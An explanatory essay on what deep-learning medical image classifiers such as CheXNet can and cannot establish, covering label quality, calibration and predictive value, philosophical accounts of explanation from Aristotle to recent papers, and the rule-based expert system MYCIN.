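# Image classifiers that say what something is but not why: the epistemic limits of deep-learning image recognition

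## How an image classifier turns a picture into a verdict

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one or more categories, usually with a score. Phones use classifiers to sort photographs, and hospitals use them to look for disease on scans. Most current classifiers use deep learning, in which a program adjusts millions of numbers by working through examples already labelled with an answer, so no programmer writes down what a tumour looks like. The verdicts can be very accurate, but they come without a criterion that a doctor could state, check against the scan and dispute. What such a verdict establishes is a question for the theory of knowledge as much as for engineering, and it matters most in medicine, where errors can do serious harm and patients expect reasons.

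A hospital's classifier processes a chest X-ray from a patient with a cough and a fever, and outputs "pneumonia 0.90". This is the result of a very long calculation, although it reads like a colleague's opinion, roughly "I'm ninety per cent sure". Its worth to the doctor depends on how the calculation came to have its particular terms and on what anyone has checked about it since.

### From pixels to a score

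*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies chest X-rays. The model is old, but its basic structure is still used. The software shrinks the X-ray to a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, roughly 50,000 brightness values, and passes them through 121 layers. Each layer is made up of units. A unit takes numbers from earlier layers, multiplies each by a weight (an adjustable number that may be negative), adds the products and passes on the total. Between layers, a simple nonlinear rule changes the totals, commonly by turning every negative one into zero. Without a nonlinear rule, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single layer, which can't do much with pictures.

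The last layer holds a single unit. Its total is the score, which can be any number at all, so one more formula, the sigmoid function, squeezes the score s into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The classifier rescales its total score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of −2.2 becomes 0.10, 0 becomes 0.50 and 2.2 becomes 0.90, so "Pneumonia 0.90" means that the total score for pneumonia was 2.2.

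A toy network makes this easy to follow by hand. Its input is a four-pixel picture, where brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top row is 0.2 and 0.9, and the bottom row is 0.4 and 0.8. Two units, A and B, each receive all four values, and a final unit combines their totals and adds a constant of 0.2.

- Unit A: (−1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.8) = 2.4
- Unit B: (1 × 0.2) + (−2 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.8) = 0.4
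- Score: (1 × 2.4) + (−1 × 0.4) + 0.2 = 2.2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.90

Every step can be inspected, but none of them involves a medical finding. Dimming the top-right pixel from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers the output to 0.45, so that pixel matters a good deal. But this describes only the arithmetic and doesn't explain what a bright top-right corner has to do with an infected lung.

The toy has eleven adjustable numbers. A real network has millions, and no single one of them encodes anything about pneumonia. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, from 2016, the machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compares the problem of locating what a network has learned to asking where in your brain the first digit of your phone number is. Opacity is the condition in which people cannot follow, in terms they understand, how a system gets from input to output. It doesn't require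 secrecy, since a hospital could print out every weight and still not understand how the network reached its verdict.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights, which start out random or are carried over from another task. CheXNet began with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Rajpurkar and colleagues then trained it on 98,637 chest X-rays in batches of 16, each labeled 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia.

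An error measure called cross-entropy compares the output for each image with its label. If the label is 1, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the output, so an output of 0.90 gives an error of only 0.11. If the label is 0, the same output gives an error of 2.30. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions.

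Training adjusts the toy network's weights in small steps, shown here for the final unit. If the four-pixel picture is labelled 0, the output of 0.90 is too high by 0.90. Training multiplies this error by unit A's output, 2.4, and subtracts a tenth of the product from unit A's weight, which drops from 1 to 0.784. It adjusts unit B's weight and the constant in the same way, and the three changes together lower the score to 1.58 and the output to 0.83. After enough rounds on enough pictures, the outputs settle close to the labels.

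If the label had been 1, the same picture would have moved the weights in the opposite direction. The training procedure does not check labels against the patient, so the meaning of "pneumonia" in the output comes from the people or software that did the labelling.

### Where the labels come from

For a suspected cancer, the label may come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue. It may also come from what later happened to the patient. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network trained on old mammograms, each labelled by whether the woman went on to develop breast cancer. A panel can also decide the label by vote. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a set of chest X-rays labelled by majority vote of three radiologists, who looked only at the images.

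Because all of this is slow, most of the big public collections of chest X-rays instead use labels from software that searches the written radiology reports for the names of diseases. CheXNet and many later models were trained on such labels. The software can mislabel an X-ray when the report says a disease is absent. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", where consolidation means lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter instead of air. The software labelled that X-ray as pneumonia, and training on it would push a model's weights towards classifying similar X-rays as diseased.

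That case is not unusual. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review 120 images from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with only 15 to 45 per cent of the pneumonia labels, depending on the radiologist and the collection. In one collection, at least one radiologist disputed 70 labels, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of those cases. The images themselves are part of the problem, though, since the two radiologists disagreed with each other on about one image in five.

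An earlier check found that the labels were slightly more accurate for pneumonia and much less accurate for some other diseases. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner re-read 50 images per label from CheXNet's source collection. Of the pneumonia labels, 60 per cent were correct under a generous rule and 50 per cent under a rule closer to clinical practice. For emphysema, a disease of the lung's air sacs, only 14 per cent were correct under the generous rule. Most of the X-rays with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, a different condition in which air is trapped under the skin. Better text software wouldn't fix every wrong label, because a report that reads "no change compared to previous" doesn't describe what is in the picture.

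Labels also serve as the reference standard, the independent finding used to judge whether a verdict is right. That independence is lost if the same software labeled both the training and test images, and a network that has learned the software's mistakes then scores well for repeating them, as Oakden-Rayner warned. Label errors that the network does not share lower its score instead. In simulations with labels that language models had extracted from reports, *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found that label errors systematically lowered the measured performance of good diagnostic models.

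Even careful testing can use a standard that doesn't reliably show whether a patient has the disease. Rajpurkar and colleagues reported that CheXNet exceeded radiologists at detecting pneumonia. Using 420 images, they compared the network's labels with those of four radiologists, and each radiologist's labels with those of the other three and the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. These scores measure agreement among readers of X-rays, none of whom had the patient's history.

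### Counting hits and false alarms

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the software flags the scan. Suppose the classifier then processes 1,000 scans, and a trustworthy reference standard finds disease in 100 of them.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

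Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90 per cent. A doctor looking at a flagged scan instead needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged scans that are true cases. Here that is 90 of 180, so half the flagged scans are false alarms.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is among the patients. Suppose the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used in a screening programme where one person in a hundred has the disease. Of 1,000 scans, 10 now show disease, and the classifier flags 9 of those along with 99 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value falls to 8 per cent. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested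 two chest X-ray classifiers on images from three sites and found that between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were false.

The choice of threshold is a medical question because it depends on which mistake is worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The usual threshold is 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one on a woman who has cancer.

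Researchers often prefer to report the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table above doesn't include the scores needed to calculate this area.

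The area under the curve depends only on rank order, so it is little help in interpreting a single score of 0.90. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the area unchanged, even though every patient would then appear safe. A milder version happens in practice. Chapagai and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford, where one model's average area fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. At the thresholds set in the first hospital, however, the same model's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42 per cent to under 1 per cent. The model still ranked the scans well, but nearly all the true cases of oedema now scored below the threshold.

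### What the 0.90 means

A score of 0.90 can be read as a 90% probability that the scan is a case only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the scans that score about 0.90 turn out to be cases. The sigmoid guarantees only that the score is between 0 and 1, not that it is calibrated.

CheXNet's training shows how far apart the two can be. Pneumonia was rare in the collection, so Rajpurkar and colleagues multiplied the error on each pneumonia scan by the share of scans without pneumonia, and the error on each of the others by the share with it. In a collection with the proportions of the table, those multipliers would be 0.9 and 0.1. Now take a group of scans that the network cannot tell apart, half of them with pneumonia. The output that makes the group's total error smallest is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), which is 0.90. A network that had learned its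 task perfectly would print 0.90 for an even chance. (The version of CheXNet that covers fourteen diseases dropped the weighting.)

Networks without such weighting tend to err in the same direction. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the confidence scores of the deep networks of the day were higher than their accuracy. They attributed this to training that continues after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, when the error can be reduced further only by pushing the outputs closer to 0 and 1. They corrected it by multiplying every score by a single number fitted on held-out data. If that number were one half, the patient's 2.2 would become 1.1 and the 0.90 would become 0.75, although the X-ray and the ranking of patients would be unchanged.

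*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) shows that the fault persists, reporting some miscalibration in every chest X-ray model it examined, mostly towards overconfidence. A model can also be well calibrated on average but miscalibrated for particular groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) detected no overall miscalibration in two recalibrated chest X-ray classifiers, but the predictions were too high for some groups of similar patients and too low for others.

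The classifier produces a number whatever image it is given. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a chest X-ray classifier a photograph of a cat in place of every X-ray. It answered yes to 84 per cent of the questions about whether some finding was present.

The doctor can read the 0.90 as a frequency only if somebody has checked calibration on patients like this one. It is then the frequency with which scans given that score are labelled pneumonia under a particular reference standard. Without that check, the score only ranks the scan above those with lower scores. It doesn't measure how severe the pneumonia is or identify what in the picture produced the score, which may not be the lungs at all. Nor does it explain why the answer is pneumonia in any sense a patient would recognise.

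### What reads medical images now

Networks built for one task, like CheXNet, are still used, and one of the two classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues trained in 2026 has the same 121-layer design. Other classifiers use a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers useful for many purposes. *From Adults to Children* (2026) surveys the encoders made for chest X-rays. Some learn from images paired with reports, while others, such as RAD-DINO, learn from images alone. A developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train a small final layer for each finding. The classifier that Lotfinia and colleagues tried on the cat was built this way.

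The newest systems are general models that take both images and text and can answer questions or draft whole reports. Lotfinia and colleagues also gave the cat photograph to several of these. Only Gemma-4-26B mostly declined to answer, on the ground that there was no chest. Two others answered no to every question about a finding, and LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every one, as it did with real X-rays. On the real X-rays, none of the general models tested beat the small classifier on RAD-DINO at judging whether a finding was present. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent, while two radiologists scored 86 and 82.

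Pretrained models have also been cleared for clinical use. In a letter of 7 January, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared a system from the company Aidoc that picks out urgent CT scans of the body. According to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*, it uses a single foundation model (a large pretrained network) to cover 14 conditions. The company reports an average sensitivity of 97 per cent and specificity of 98 per cent for the 11 new ones. Even with these excellent figures, the system would raise about as many false alarms as true ones for a condition present in 20 of every 1,000 scans.

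There is little evidence on whether the outputs of such models can be treated as probabilities. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted pretrained models to medical images. About a quarter had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and only ten reported anything on calibration or uncertainty.

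## Knowing that something is so and knowing why

Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, from the fourth century BC, contains a classic account of the difference between knowing a fact and knowing the reason for it. His main example comes from astronomy. Stars twinkle and planets don't. Aristotle takes it from observation that whatever doesn't twinkle is near, so one can conclude that the planets are near.

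Aristotle accepts that the planets' not twinkling proves they are near, but it doesn't explain their nearness, because it isn't what makes them near. He gets an explanation by reversing the argument so that it goes from cause to effect: the planets are near, whatever is near does not twinkle, and so the planets do not twinkle. Both arguments use the same facts, so a person could know all of them and still get the explanation backwards.

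Aristotle's account of the cause was wrong. In *Heavens* he suggests that sight works by a ray from the eye, which reaches the planets at full strength but trembles by the time it gets to the stars. Stars actually twinkle because moving air bends their light. A planet is close enough to appear as a tiny disc, so the flickers from different parts of it average out. The inference from steady light to nearness works under either theory.

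One person can know that something is so while another knows why. Aristotle writes that doctors know that round wounds heal more slowly, and geometers know why. He doesn't give the reason, but a common reading is that wounds close from the edge inwards and a circle has the shortest edge for its area. A round wound of four square centimetres has an edge of about 7 centimetres, while a cut of the same area, four centimetres by one, has an edge of 10. A doctor can warn a patient about slow healing without knowing the geometry.

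Reading an X-ray usually involves the same kind of inference as the proof that the planets are near. The radiologist sees a white patch and concludes that the patient has pneumonia, but it is the pneumonia that causes the patch. The infection fills the lung's air sacs with fluid, which blocks more X-rays than air does. So the radiologist's diagnosis, like the classifier's, establishes the fact without explaining it. But the radiologist can also reason from cause to effect and explain why pneumonia produces a white patch.

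### Three questions about one scan

Someone who asks "why?" about the output "pneumonia 0.90" may be asking about the patient, about the software or about what to believe:

- Why does this patient have pneumonia?
- Why did the classifier output 0.90?
- Why should anyone believe, on the strength of that output, that the patient has pneumonia?

Suppose the hospital has checked the classifier against laboratory tests on several thousand of its own patients and found it well calibrated. That gives the doctor a good reason to believe the output. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, would consider that reason sufficient. Yet it may be that nobody knows what in the image produced the score, or how the patient fell ill.

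Now suppose the hospital has never made that check, but an engineer experiments on the image. X-rays usually carry a small letter, L or R, to show which side is which. The engineer swaps the letter for one from another X-ray, changes nothing else, and sees the score fall from 0.90 to 0.20. This largely explains the output. It doesn't settle whether the patient has pneumonia, since people whose X-rays carry that sort of letter can have it too, and it doesn't explain the illness.

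Or suppose nobody has tested the classifier, but the patient had a stroke last week, has trouble swallowing and has breathed food into the lungs, where the laboratory finds bacteria growing. The doctors then know why the patient has pneumonia. They still have no reason to rely on the 0.90, because the classifier might have given an unrelated photograph the same score.

The questions affect one another, since a sensible doctor who hears about the letter will trust the score less. But trust and understanding are still separate problems, as Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Astronomers reconstruct pictures of black holes from sparse radio data, and machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks, and that there is then little need to look inside the model.

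The question about the software always has an answer of a sort. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that four standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks of any size. Two of the accounts are based on laws, one on causal processes and one on mechanisms. On this view, the toy network's arithmetic explains its 0.90, and a list of several million multiplications would explain a real network's output. Explanations of larger networks are harder for people to understand, so the useful work is turning them into explanations people can follow. This seems right, but it leaves open what a person must be able to do to count as understanding.

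### What it takes to understand why

Explanatory understanding means grasping why something is so, which includes being able to say what would differ if the causes differed. In 2016 the philosopher Alison Hills proposed that a person who understands why something is so must correctly believe that a certain reason explains it, and must also have six abilities. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), lists them. Take a white patch in the lower left lung as the thing to explain, and fluid in the air sacs there as the reason. A person who understands why the patch is there can:

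1. follow an explanation of the patch that someone else gives;
2. explain the patch in their own words;
3. infer from the fluid that the X-ray will probably show a patch;
4. infer what would follow from a slightly different cause, for instance that fluid in the right lung would put the patch on the right;
5. give the fluid as the explanation when told about the patch;
6. give the right explanation of a slightly different picture, for instance that a white area which shifts when the patient lies down comes from fluid around the lung, not in it.

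A student who has only memorised "white patch, pneumonia" might name the disease correctly every time and still lack most of the six abilities on this list. A doctor who reads the output "pneumonia 0.90" gains none of them from it, and any the doctor already has came from medical school.

Hills's fourth and sixth abilities resemble a test that Aristotle applies to bad explanations, in which a supposed cause fails if changing it wouldn't make the right difference. One explanation that fails is that a wall doesn't breathe because it isn't an animal. If not being an animal caused the wall not to breathe, then being an animal should cause breathing, but Aristotle held that some animals don't breathe.

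Beisbart combines Hills's account with others into five conditions, which he models on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. The person must have an explanation, and it must be correct, at least in its main points. They must also accept it, be able to draw inferences from it and be justified in accepting it. Beisbart adds the last condition, which Hills does not require. He defines an explanation as an argument that leads to the fact in question, contains nothing irrelevant and has some explanatory ingredient. He does not specify that ingredient, which could be a law of nature, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern of reasoning that unifies many different phenomena.

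### A network's output as an argument

Beisbart asks whether training a network, running it and reading off the result is enough to understand why the result is so. His main example is weather forecasting. One group trained 32 networks to forecast four variables, including temperature, over the globe. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers had put in almost no knowledge of how weather works.

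Mathematically, a trained network is a function f that turns inputs into outputs. Beisbart therefore treats each result as the conclusion of an argument with two premises, which for the weather come to this:

(i) The input describes today's weather correctly.
(d) The weather behaves in such a way that f turns a correct description of today into a correct description of tomorrow.
(r) So the output describes tomorrow's weather correctly.

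The conclusion follows, and a long run of good forecasts is evidence for premise (d). But (d) is in effect the claim that the network works. It isn't a known law, and it includes no cause or mechanism. It may be possible to break (d) down into smaller assumptions, including, say, a law about air pressure, but nobody can tell from the training procedure and the results alone. Beisbart argues only that the people who use networks typically don't know whether the networks contain explanations.

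The remaining conditions then fail too, because people can't accept, justify or reason from an explanation they can't state. At most, they can believe that the network contains one, much as you can believe that a friend knows where the party is without knowing yourself.

A conventional weather simulation may also involve more steps than anyone could follow. But its programmers built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, so they know that each forecast is derived partly from physical laws. The main difficulty is therefore that people have no description of what the network does in terms of wind, heat and pressure, rather than the amount of calculation involved.

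Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network. They trained it on the orbits of bodies in the solar system, then searched for a simple formula that matched its internal values. But Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws from the start.

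One reply is that users can learn by experiment, changing the input and running the network again, as with the dimmed pixel in the toy picture. Beisbart answers that these users anticipate results without an explanation to base their expectations on, and that if they need the network to do the inferring, the understanding belongs at best to the person and the computer together. The second point is weak, since people who calculate with pencil and paper still get credit for understanding. The first is stronger, as the pixel example showed.

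Another reply is that a network which succeeds over an enormous range of cases must have picked up the real causes. Beisbart does not object to this in principle, but thinks that networks are too narrow for it to apply. That point is weaker now that general models handle images and text of almost every kind. However, Lotfinia and colleagues found that broader models did no better than narrower ones in their comparison on chest X-rays.

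### From forecasts to diagnoses

Beisbart sets classification aside to keep the wording simple, but his argument can be applied to the chest X-ray. The first premise is that the pixels correctly record how much radiation passed through each part of the chest. The second is that f turns such records into correct findings for patients like this one. The conclusion is that the patient has pneumonia, or very probably has it if the score is 0.90 and well calibrated.

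The main objection also applies here, because the second premise explains no more than it did for the weather. A hospital may know that f gets the diagnosis right without knowing whether f relies on fluid in the lung, the patient's posture or the letter in the corner.

Beisbart supports his argument with the idea that an explanation of an event could have been used to predict it beforehand, but he notes that this doesn't apply to classification. A forecasting network starts from today's weather, which helps to cause tomorrow's, so anyone who deciphered f might find causes and effects in the right order. An X-ray is an effect of the disease, so even a complete and readable account of how f gets from the patch to the pneumonia would normally run from effect to cause, like the proof that the planets are near. An image sometimes shows a cause too, such as a tumour that blocks an airway, which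 can bring on pneumonia behind it. But a diagnostic classifier is generally further from explaining its result than a forecasting network is.

In another way, a classifier comes closer than the weather networks to explaining why. The weather networks output long lists of numbers in which a person has to find the thunderstorm, and much of each list has nothing to do with the storm. A classifier outputs the category itself, and a category can include an explanation. Later in the same work, Aristotle argues that "what it is and why it is are the same". An eclipse of the moon is its loss of light when the earth gets in the way, so the definition of an eclipse also explains why the moon has gone dark. Similarly, "pneumonia" names a lung disease that explains the cough, the fever and the patch, so a doctor can learn from a correct classification why the patient is coughing.

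But that explanation comes from medicine. If the programmers had named the category "class 7", the score would still be 0.90 and nobody would learn anything about the cough. Some labels, such as "lung opacity", only describe what is in the picture and explain very little even when they are right.

### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that philosophers who worry about opacity are focusing on the wrong problem. She begins with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coins are placed on a board with some empty squares. If fewer than 30 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no more coins need to move. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where up to 70 per cent of its neighbours are of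 the other kind.

Nobody needs to follow each coin, or know what programming language a computer version uses, to learn from this that mild preferences could produce segregation. Finding out whether they did so in any real city requires evidence about why people move house, and researchers did not produce any until years later. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it models "link uncertainty". Good evidence for the link can turn a model that shows only how something could come about into one that helps explain how it actually does.

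Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks this network can help doctors understand and explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from hospital records. It did well on schizophrenia, which is hard to predict, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected that because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, having been tested didn't distinguish the patients who would develop it. If so, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that it can't yet explain why people develop the diseases it predicts.

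The third network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it could tell which was gay 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although they acknowledged that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming. The link is very weak in this case. Sullivan argues that opacity can't explain the difference between the three networks, since they are equally opaque.

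The comparison shows that opacity isn't the only obstacle, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Dermatology connects the look of moles with melanoma, but somebody still has to find out what this network responds to in order to connect its score with the look of moles. Sullivan grants part of this. She relies on heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the output, to give a rough idea of what a network uses. She also accepts that people could explain very little with a system if they knew only its inputs and outputs.

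In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue against Sullivan that people's poor understanding of networks limits what they can understand with them. In his later paper, Beisbart adds that strong evidence for the link might not help. Even if thousands of biopsies confirmed that the mole classifier tracks a real correlation, its users still wouldn't know whether it contains an explanation.

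The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the melanoma example, Sullivan mostly explains why a doctor should biopsy a mole, which is close to explaining why anyone should believe the verdict. Beisbart wants to know why this patient has the disease, and on that question he has the better argument. Sullivan herself allows that some simple classifiers, such as those that read handwritten digits, may have no explanatory question to answer.

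### Using an unexplained output as a lead

An output that explains nothing can still help people find an explanation. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which researchers come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they defend them. The philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to deep learning, arguing that an opaque model can guide a discovery without having to justify it. But opacity is clearly a problem, Duede (2022) writes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, when people treat the output itself as a claim that only an examination of the process behind it could justify.

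Opacity can be harmless during discovery, as a mathematical result from 2021 shows. Researchers suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and their algebra, and trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, which persuaded them that there was a connection to find. They worked out that three of the measurements mattered most, guessed at a formula, found exceptions, revised it and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it is valid regardless of where the idea came from.

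Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, measure the worth of pursuing an idea as the expected gain in knowledge minus the time, money and effort it is expected to take. They average both over three possible outcomes, which are accepting the idea, rejecting it and remaining undecided. A network can raise the expected gain by suggesting plausible ideas, or reduce the resources needed to investigate them. In their view, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does both. They also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists may take some ideas to be more promising than they are because such tools are quick and easy to use.

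A hospital can treat the same score as a lead or as a final claim. If "pneumonia 0.90" prompts the doctor to order laboratory tests, the tests provide the justification and it matters little where the score came from. If the hospital starts treatment on the score alone, or sends everybody who scores below 0.10 home without further examination, the score itself needs justifying. Cases missed this way are hard to discover because nobody orders tests to follow up a low score.

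### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even if a hospital had a highly reliable classifier and a method that faithfully reported what it computes, these wouldn't show how the disease works. Reliability tests compare the model's outputs with what turns out to be true, while faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the model. Neither test compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so higher scores on both wouldn't show whether the two match.

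Oh and Jin argue from three cases, each harder to detect than the one before. The first involves real networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Explanation methods correctly showed that the networks relied in part on the letters marking left and right, which correlated with the diagnosis because the infected and uninfected X-rays came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations had highlighted the letters in the same way as cloudy areas of lung, so people needed to know about radiology and where the images came from to see that only the letters were irrelevant.

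If sick patients held themselves differently for an X-ray in every hospital where anyone could test, a model that relied on posture and a model that relied on signs of the disease would give identical outputs. Testing more patients would never distinguish the models. A sick patient in a healthy person's posture would distinguish them immediately, but researchers would have to arrange that case on purpose, for instance by finding a ward that X-rays everyone in the same position. They would think of doing so only if they already suspected that a model might be relying on posture.

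This case is less damaging than it looks. The two models have identical test records, but faithful explanations would show that one relies on the lungs and the other on the set of the shoulders. Most radiologists would immediately object to the shoulders. Oh and Jin can rightly reply that the radiologists' knowledge comes from outside the model, which is their point. But there is plenty of outside knowledge about a disease as well understood as pneumonia. The argument is much stronger when researchers claim that a network has found a new sign of disease, because there may then be nothing to check the claim against.

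In the last case the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and uses no irrelevant feature, but its inner workings might still be quite different from the phenomenon's. For example, one program can average two numbers by adding them and halving the sum, and another by halving their difference and adding that to the smaller number. The programs always give the same answer, and a faithful report on either would describe its steps correctly. But if something in nature also produced averages, neither report would show how nature does it, so a scientist whose model happened to work the same way would have a true belief by luck.

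One objection is that the same argument would apply to any scientific theory, since each has possible rivals that fit the same observations, yet scientists still find out how things work through experiments, established theory and a preference for simple accounts. Oh and Jin accept that such outside evidence can make a model's structure a serious hypothesis, so the gap they describe isn't peculiar to neural networks. It is harder to close with a network because the parts of a theory refer to things in the world that researchers can test one by one, while a network's weights refer to nothing in particular until somebody interprets them. Engineers can build known causes into a model's design, but then the knowledge comes from the engineers, as it did with the network that recovered Newton's law.

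Oh and Jin overstate the last case in one respect. They count counterfactual relations, meaning what would happen if something were different, as part of a phenomenon's structure. A model that matched the weather on every possible input would correctly predict what tomorrow would be like if today had been colder, whatever its internal steps. That prediction is real information about how weather works. An equally perfect X-ray classifier would not give the same kind of information about pneumonia, because its input is an effect of the disease. Adding a white patch to the image might raise the classifier's score, but it wouldn't make the patient ill.

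## Expert systems and the reasons they could state

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a diagnostic program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections and let them read its reasoning line by line. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules drawn from human experts. Specialists in infectious disease supplied the rules, first for blood infections and later for meningitis, which affects the membranes around the brain. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

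Van Melle gives a typical rule in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. Gram-negative bacteria lose the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain, and anaerobic ones grow without oxygen. The rule is articulable, meaning that people can state it in words, check it against a case and dispute it. A microbiologist can test each condition on the organism, and a specialist who disagrees can point to the part that is wrong.

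### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN began with what it needed to find out and looked for rules that could supply it, a method called backward chaining. In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a goal, such as the identity of an organism.
2. Find all the rules that draw a conclusion about that goal.
3. Check each rule's conditions. If a condition depends on something unknown, make that the new goal and return to step 2.
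4. If no rule can supply the missing fact, ask the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know either, ignore the rule.

In one session, MYCIN was used to identify an organism from a blood culture. Rule 3 could help if the organism's family was known. Rule 37 could help determine the family, but it depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could determine that, so MYCIN prompted the doctor for the answer.

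### Putting numbers on the rules

The specialists seldom stated a conclusion as certain. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, they said that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion. The builders therefore gave most of the rules, and every conclusion, a certainty factor. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, defines this as a number from −1 to +1 that expresses the degree of belief in a hypothesis. The program treats a hypothesis as proved at +1 and disproved at −1. A value of 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against the hypothesis balances.

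Rule 37 has a strength of 0.8 and four conditions. The organism must be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient must have caught the infection outside hospital. If the doctor is certain about the stain, the shape and the hospital, those conditions each stand at 1. MYCIN had worked out from another rule, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism was facultative. A set of conditions is only as strong as its weakest member, so the premise as a whole stands at 0.8. The program multiplies this by the strength of the rule:

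0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

That is the support for the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have counted it as false and not applied the rule.

When two rules support the same conclusion, their strengths X and Y combine as X + Y(1 − X). Strengths of 0.4 and 0.2 therefore give

0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52

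The first rule leaves the evidence 0.6 short of certainty, and the second closes a fifth of that gap. Applying the rules in the opposite order gives the same result.

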